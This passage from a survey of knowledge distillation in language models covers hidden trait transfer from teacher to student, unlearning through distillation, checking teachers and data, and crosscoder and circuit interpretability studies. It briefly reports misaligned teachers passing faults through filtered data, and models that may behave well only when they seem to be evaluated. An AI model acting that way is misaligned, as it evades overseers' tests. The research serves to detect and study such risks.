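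To separate the teacher's influence from that of the text, the researchers had one harmful teacher supply soft targets on text written by a model with a different fault. The student's faults resembled those of the teacher that supplied the probabilities more than those of the model that wrote the text. Well-behaved teachers also brought misaligned students back close to the original model's behaviour, with all three kinds of training.

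Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation passes preferences between different models more easily than number sequences do. The student models continued passages of ordinary text, and a filter removed passages that mentioned the preferred animal. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model.

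Much of this happens because a bear-loving teacher gives "bear" a little extra probability in many places where the student didn't write it, and a student that matches the teacher's whole list of probabilities copies this directly. In a version that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer. After the removal, almost no transfer remained between two Pythia models of different sizes. Some remained when both models had the same base, so the less obvious route probably contributed there as well.

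This matters for methods such as those Zhipu and Xiaomi use to combine skills, because the teachers are versions of the student's own model, and unwanted traits pass most easily between models that share an origin.

### Abilities that distillation leaves behind

Distillation can also remove abilities. When developers try to make a model unlearn a dangerous ability, the usual methods only suppress it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and then suppressed its Korean. They distilled this model into a student with the same architecture but random starting weights, and the student learned English. When they tried to teach the student Korean, it learned much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never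 seen the language. The results were similar when they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

A control experiment shows that the starting weights were responsible. Lee and colleagues trained two students to imitate a model that had never learned Korean, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but only the first relearned Korean quickly. Two models can therefore behave alike and still differ in how quickly they pick up a skill with further training.

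These results fit the number experiments. An owl-loving teacher still has its preference, which slightly changes everything it writes, and a student that started from the same weights responds similarly to those changes. A well-suppressed ability has little effect on the teacher's outputs, and a randomly initialized student has no earlier knowledge of Korean to recover. Tang and colleagues' results on transfer between models with different starting weights suggest that random initialization wouldn't completely protect a student from a preference the teacher still has.

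Starting from random weights means paying for something close to pre-training. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

A larger α erases more, but the model then takes longer to repair, and β sets the strength of the noise. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

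### Checking the teacher and the data

Removing harmful text is still worthwhile, because a student would learn from it directly. But a clean dataset doesn't show that its source is safe, so a developer should test the teacher before using it. If a fault appears only later, the developer also needs a record of which model wrote the data.

Testing the teacher has limits too. The French-speaking teacher would have passed any test that contained no women's names. Cloud and colleagues worry about models that behave well only when they appear to be under evaluation. Even an accurate measure of a teacher's preference doesn't show how much of it the student will pick up. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that mentioned a love of bears either at the start or the end. The teachers came out about equally fond of bears, but those trained on documents that mentioned it at the start passed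 on much less of that fondness.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a way to look for some hidden traits in training data. The method searches for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write that data. From number sequences alone, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It could also identify the trait in data from which a student had learned nothing. Such a result isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Feng, Springer and colleagues showed that the same data can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another. The method needs access to a suitable model's internals. The main tests also used teachers that had received a short instruction, so a fault acquired through fine-tuning may be harder to put into words.

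A developer who trains on text can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's, or by mixing several teachers that don't share a fault. A different base model gives much less protection in on-policy distillation.

The student needs its own tests in either case. The most informative comparison is with a second student trained the same way by a version of the teacher from before it acquired the suspected trait. The tests should also cover related traits, since a check for emerald alone could miss a preference for green.

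## Looking inside teacher and student with open weights

Most of the results so far come from comparing what the teacher and the student write. When both models' weights are public, researchers can also compare the models' internal computations and change them to test an explanation.

### What each level of access allows

| Available to the researcher | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text | Testing answers, counting words, training a student on them |
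| Token probabilities | Measuring how far apart teacher and student are at each token, and how words in the prompt affect an answer |
| Weights | Reading and editing internal activity |
| Checkpoints from during training | Finding out when a change appeared, and at which stage |
| Training data | Repeating the training with one thing changed |

Text is the least informative, and the provider can alter it. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, proposed deleting some of the sentences that most influence the rest of a model's reasoning, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The solution was still legible and had the same final answer, but students learned less from it.

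The researchers needed the teacher's weights to choose the sentences. They looked at its attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, and picked out those that repeatedly attended to the same few sentences. With the student's weights, they could also check whether the student relied on the same sentences. For a 3B Llama student and its 7B teacher, the rank correlation between the sentences they attended to was already 0.70 before distillation and rose to 0.78 after the student trained on the teacher's mathematics solutions.

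Probabilities allow a different kind of test. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, hid words in a prompt and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. In one of their examples, "green hand" should lead to "beginner". Let v be the logarithm of the answer's odds. The effect of having both words together is then

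v(both) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

With made-up scores of 1.0, −3.8, −3.5 and −4.0, this comes to 4.3, so almost all of the effect comes from the combination. The researchers compared the strongest tenth of such combinations in a LLaMA-7B student with those in its 13B teacher. The overlap was 21% before distillation and 22% to 32% after it, depending on the distillation method. Random selection would give 10%. The analysis requires 1,024 versions of a ten-word prompt, and a service that returns only the top 20 probabilities will often leave out the answer being scored.

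Models with open weights don't always come with their training data. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) wanted an instruction-tuned Llama 3 as a teacher, but Meta hasn't released the data behind its own version, so they fine-tuned the base model on Alpaca's dataset instead. Earlier checkpoints can also be unavailable. Yang and colleagues couldn't get the earlier version of their 30B teacher that ExOPD needed as a reference.

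### One dictionary for several models

In each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers (1,536 in DeepSeek's 1.5B R1 student). A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of these lists that tend to be active on one recognisable kind of text, such as place names.

A crosscoder is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for several models at once. Its encoder converts the models' activity on a token into a short list of active features. A separate decoder for each model then tries to rebuild that model's activity from the list:

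feature strengths = f(encoder₁ · activity₁ + encoder₂ · activity₂ + … + constant)

rebuilt activity of model m = decoderₘ · feature strengths

The function f sets all but the strongest features to zero, and training minimizes the error in the rebuilt activity. Each feature has one strength per token but a separate direction in each model, so models of different widths can share it. The length of that direction shows how much the feature contributes to the model. If the lengths in three models are 1, 1 and 3, the last model's share of the total length is 60%.

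In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), Yu, Ye and colleagues trained crosscoders on three models: a student before on-policy distillation, the same student afterwards, and the teacher. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, about 50 of which were active on a typical token. The researchers count a model as dominating a feature if its share is over 50%.

### Reading each checkpoint separately

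A crosscoder produces a single list of feature strengths for all three models, so the list doesn't show which model made a feature active. Giving the crosscoder one student version's activity at a time doesn't solve this. The two versions' activity differs by only 7% to 12%, so the crosscoder hardly needs to learn during training how much weight to give each.

Suppose a single number describes the student's activity, and it is 10 before distillation and 10.5 after. The encoder multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. The table compares two possible pairs of weights.

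| What we enter | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions, as in training | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Only the later version, in its own place | 10.5 | −10.5 |
| The earlier version in both places | 20 | 20 |
| The later version in both places | 21 | 21 |

The two pairs give nearly the same result in training, so chance largely decides which one the crosscoder learns. When we enter only the later version, the two pairs give opposite results. When we enter the same version in both places, only the sum of the weights matters, and both pairs show a rise from 20 to 21.

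Yu and colleagues call this the swap readout. They keep the teacher's activity the same, so any difference must come from the student. The method also works on versions of the student that the crosscoder wasn't trained on.

### Three teachers and no new features

The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, which averaged 41.6% on three mathematics competitions before distillation. Li and colleagues had already used all three teachers with this student.

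| | JustRL-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy (%) | 60.5 | 71.1 | 62.0 |
| Student's accuracy afterwards (%) | 56.6 | 49.4 | 43.5 |
| Gap recovery rate | 80% | 26% | 9% |
| Features dominated by the teacher | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| Features dominated by the distilled student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequently used features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

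A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active, measured on three million tokens of text that the crosscoder hadn't trained on. No feature disappeared if it had been active at least 10 times before distillation, and no new feature became active that often. The student didn't acquire the teachers' own features either, since its average share of them stayed at 19%. Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation mostly changes how the student uses features it already shares with the teacher.

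The three experiments support this less strongly than the table suggests, because none clearly combined a successful student with a teacher that had useful features of its own. JustRL-1.5B had no features of its own to pass on, because it is a version of the student with extra reinforcement learning. According to *OPRD* (2026), the final-layer activity of these two models already had a cosine similarity of 95% before distillation, where 100% means the same direction. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the student hardly changed. Skywork's model did have features of its own, but the ones shown in the paper respond to film titles, religious texts and the ends of LaTeX environments, which training on mathematics was unlikely to pass on.

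A feature's firing rate can also stay the same while the tokens it fires on change, for example if it stops firing on 100 tokens and starts firing on 100 others. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, about 12% of the features active on a typical token differed before and after distillation.

### Where the reasoning changes direction

Some features fire on words such as "Wait", "So" and "maybe" that signal backtracking, a conclusion or another possible approach. These features make up 0.4% of all features but 12% of the 50 that changed most with JustRL-1.5B.

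| Feature | Change in the student | Teacher compared with the original student |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −35% | −34% |
| So / Therefore | −35% | −36% |
| maybe / perhaps | +42% | +52% |

All the models read the same text, so the first row shows that this feature became active on fewer tokens of that text, as in the teacher. It doesn't show that the student writes "Wait" 35% less often. We also can't infer that the student became less inclined to draw conclusions, because a second feature for "So" and "Therefore" was active 34% more often.

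The teacher's and student's next-token predictions differed three to four times as much at these words as elsewhere. Since this difference drives the training, it makes sense that the largest changes occurred there. Fang and colleagues had found a similar concentration on connecting phrases when they compared token probabilities.

A student might learn a new skill by combining its existing features in a new way, without forming new ones. Applying a crosscoder to Tang and Yang's students would test this, because distillation taught them a kind of calculation they had almost always failed at before.

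### What a warm-up changes

Fine-tuning a student on some of its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation often makes the distillation more effective, and we might expect this warm-up to supply the missing features. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a 4B teacher that Li and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. They warmed up the student on 704 of the teacher's correct solutions.

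| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Gap recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | |
| Warm-up only | 18.9 | 35% |
| On-policy distillation only | 17.6 | 30% |
| Warm-up, then on-policy distillation | 22.0 | 46% |
| Teacher | 36.3 | |

Training on the 704 demonstrations alone helped about as much as on-policy distillation on roughly 71,000 of the student's own answers. The tests had 100 problems with eight attempts at each, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

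The warm-up added no features either. It moved the firing rates in the same direction as on-policy distillation did, about half as far, which gave the student a head start. It also changed features that distillation by itself mostly left unchanged, such as those for the conversation format, the style of reasoning and mathematical notation. Much of this change remained after distillation.

To test whether these changes caused the better scores, the researchers imposed them on the student that had skipped the warm-up, without altering its weights:

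1. At each new token, they ran the original student and the warmed-up student on the text so far and read both with the crosscoder.
2. They took the difference between the two lists of feature strengths and used the decoder to turn it into a change in internal activity.
3. They added this change to the middle layer of the student that had skipped the warm-up, and its later layers continued from there.

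This raised the student's accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had been through both stages. These scores come from a separate set of attempts with a lower limit on answer length. Subtracting the change from the second student lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. When the researchers assigned the same changes to the wrong features, the first student didn't improve and the second didn't get worse.

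The effects are small, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.5 to 6.0 points. The experiment is good evidence that changing these features can produce the benefit. But the changes came from running the warmed-up student alongside the other student at every token, so turning each feature up or down by a fixed amount might not be enough.

### Fine-tuning that did add features

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics data. One learned from a stronger model's worked solutions and the other from rewards for correct final answers. Using crosscoders, they found that the copy trained on worked solutions had many features that were almost entirely its own and had nearly lost some of the base model's features. The copy trained with reinforcement learning had far fewer features of its own.

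The researchers saved checkpoints every fifth of a pass through the data, which also let them see when the features appeared. Many of the most distinctive features in the fine-tuned copy emerged early and stayed, while those in the copy trained with reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end. Fine-tuning also did more damage to other skills. On a test of science questions, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 51.8% with fine-tuning and rose to 89.5% with reinforcement learning.

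Shi and colleagues also found 50 features that seemed to help the reinforcement learning copy on subjects outside mathematics. Turning them off made it fail 14% to 46% of the questions it had got right, and turning them up in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of its wrong answers. But the researchers chose questions that only the trained copy had answered correctly. Any disturbance to either model could only lower that copy's score or raise the base model's, so these figures overstate the features' importance.

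*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found feature directions unique to distilled models, which could steer them towards longer or more direct reasoning. This may fit with Yu and colleagues' results, because their R1 student had learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 demonstrations before the experiments began and so already had any features that came from them. Yu and colleagues also warmed up their Qwen student very lightly, training a small set of added weights on 704 solutions, while Shi and colleagues updated every weight.

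The studies also used different types of crosscoder. The one Shi and colleagues used penalizes the length of each feature's direction in every model. If a feature contributes only a little to one model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking its direction in that model to zero, and the feature then looks exclusive to the other model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) deals with these false differences, and Yu and colleagues chose a type of crosscoder without the penalty to avoid them.

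That type can err in the other direction, by missing features that only one model has. A shared feature helps to rebuild several models' activity, so training favours it over a feature exclusive to one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, showed this on artificial data with known features, where standard crosscoders learned the exclusive features later and missed some. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of them but also produced more false positives. When they compared Llama with Qwen, a standard crosscoder found one broad Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The version with reserved features found several narrower ones, and also a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama.

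This bias matters for Yu and colleagues' main result because the change they were looking for was small. The student's activity changed by at most 12% in these runs, which is about 1.4% of its variance (0.12²). The crosscoder left about 18% of the variance unexplained, so it could have missed a few new features with almost no increase in its error. Repeating the comparison with reserved features would be a stronger test.

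### One circuit lost and one kept

A student with fewer layers than its teacher may have too few to carry out one of the teacher's methods. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, October 2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2's developers had initialized it with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, then trained it partly on GPT-2's soft targets. The comparison used two tasks for which earlier researchers had identified GPT-2's circuit, the set of internal parts that together perform the task.

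One task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to". GPT-2 preferred the correct name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. DistilGPT-2 may favour the name that appears twice, though the researchers didn't test this. GPT-2 first detects the repeated name, then suppresses it and copies the other one. The researchers found no attention head in DistilGPT-2 that did the copying.

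The other task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. DistilGPT-2 did this 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. GPT-2 does much of the comparison in head 1 of layer 9. Head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern as that head, with a correlation of 0.945.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student rebuilding the mechanism in an earlier layer. A simpler explanation is that the student inherited the head from GPT-2 and kept it through training. Layers are numbered from 0, so if layers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 were copied, GPT-2's layer 9 became DistilGPT-2's layer 4. The head also has the same number within its layer in both models. The name task probably depended on more of the missing layers.

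Overall measures of quality would not show which skill was lost. Perplexity on children's stories was 52% higher for DistilGPT-2 than for GPT-2, but no one could infer from this that DistilGPT-2 would choose the wrong name most of the time. These findings cover only two circuits in one pair of old models, so they can't establish a general rule about depth.

### Where students store long reasoning

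Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, a paper from November, looked for long reasoning in the weights themselves. They made a series of teachers by blending a reasoning model with a model that answers briefly:

teacher's weights = (1 − λ) · reasoning model + λ · short-answer model

Each teacher kept writing out its reasoning until λ passed a certain value, then largely stopped. The researchers used three such pairs of models and trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on each teacher's solutions.

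The students learned through LoRA at rank 16, so training could change each weight matrix in only 16 directions. Students whose teachers still reasoned at length shared 5 to 8 of these directions. Kim and colleagues then removed the shared directions from the weight changes. For example, removing the first direction from a change of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The table shows averages over all nine combinations of teacher pair and student, for students that learned from the unblended reasoning models.

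| Student | Reflective words per 1,000 | Tokens per answer | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |
| After distillation | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| After removing the shared directions | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |

Removing the directions almost eliminated the reflective style and restored most of the lost accuracy. These students had trained on only 1,000 to 2,300 problems, so they were probably in the early drop in accuracy that Luo and colleagues described. The experiment locates the reflective style inside these students, but it can't show where the ability to reason well is located in a student that has it.

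It is also unclear how special the shared directions are. In several combinations, removing equally large random directions from what training had changed worked nearly as well as removing the shared ones. The shared directions did clearly better than the largest components of the change for only one teacher pair and one other student. When Kim and colleagues added the shared directions at double strength to students that gave short answers, the students used reflective words but finished at most 23% of their answers.

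*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) keeps part of the base model's computation in each layer and trains a small add-on to reproduce whatever the reasoning model does differently. Kim and colleagues cite its finding that 2.4% of the add-on's features were both necessary and sufficient for the distilled model to produce hesitation words. Both studies suggest that a small part of what training changes can control this style.

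### Training the student's internal parts

Once researchers know which parts of a teacher do a task, they can train the student to match both those parts and the teacher's answers. Wadhwa and colleagues call this circuit distillation. Their teacher was an 8B Llama 3 model, and the tasks were tracking which box holds each object and working out what a story character believes.

They first found the attention heads that mattered for each task. To pair a student's heads with the teacher's, they switched off each head in turn and matched heads whose removal had similar effects on accuracy. They then trained only the student's chosen heads, with this loss:

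loss = loss on the teacher's answers + λ · Σ (1 − similarity of each pair)

Two heads count as similar if they group inputs in the same way. Prompts that produce similar activity in the teacher's head should also do so in the student's. This makes it possible to compare heads of different sizes.

| Training of the 3B student | Tracking objects (%) | Judging beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 58 |
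| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78 | 63 |
| Teacher's answers, chosen heads only | 77 | 62 |
| The same, plus randomly paired heads | 63 | 49 |
| The same, plus matching whole layers | 79 | 63 |
| The same, plus matched heads | 82 | 65 |
| Teacher | 85 | 76 |

Matching the right heads worked best on both tasks, though most of the gap on beliefs remained. Pairing heads at random did serious harm, so the benefit depends on which heads the researchers pair.

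Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether a 1B student had learned to do the object task the way the teacher does. Its heads became much more similar to the teacher's, as expected, because the loss directly rewards this similarity. Attention is better evidence. In the three pairs where the teacher's head attended most strongly to the correct object, the student's heads put 56% of their attention on that object, compared with 37% before training and 44% after training on answers alone. The relative importance of the student's heads also became more like that of the teacher's heads.

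The method requires full access to the teacher, an already identified circuit, and a student that can already do the task a little. It therefore can't be used with closed teachers or for most of what developers want from distillation.

Two related methods need the teacher's weights but not a known circuit. *OPRD* adds a term to on-policy distillation that brings the student's internal activity closer to the teacher's on the student's own answers. *OPMD* (2026) first trains small networks to translate the teacher's activity into a form the student's later layers can use, then trains the student to produce the translated activity itself.

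### Larger and closed models

The students in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and those in Yu and colleagues' study had under 2 billion. Yu and colleagues also examined only one middle layer of each model, so they would have missed any feature that formed only in a later layer.

Their result is most likely to hold when teacher and student are versions of the same model, as when Zhipu or Xiaomi merges its specialist models. It is a poor guide to cases where a company fine-tunes its model on millions of answers from another company's chatbot. Those cases are closer to Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which fine-tuning did add features.

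The makers of closed models can use these methods on their own systems. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic compared the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different points in training to track how it came to recognise tests. When a student is open but its teacher is closed, outsiders can look for new features in the student, as long as its developer has also released the pre-distillation version. But they can't check whether the teacher has the same features.
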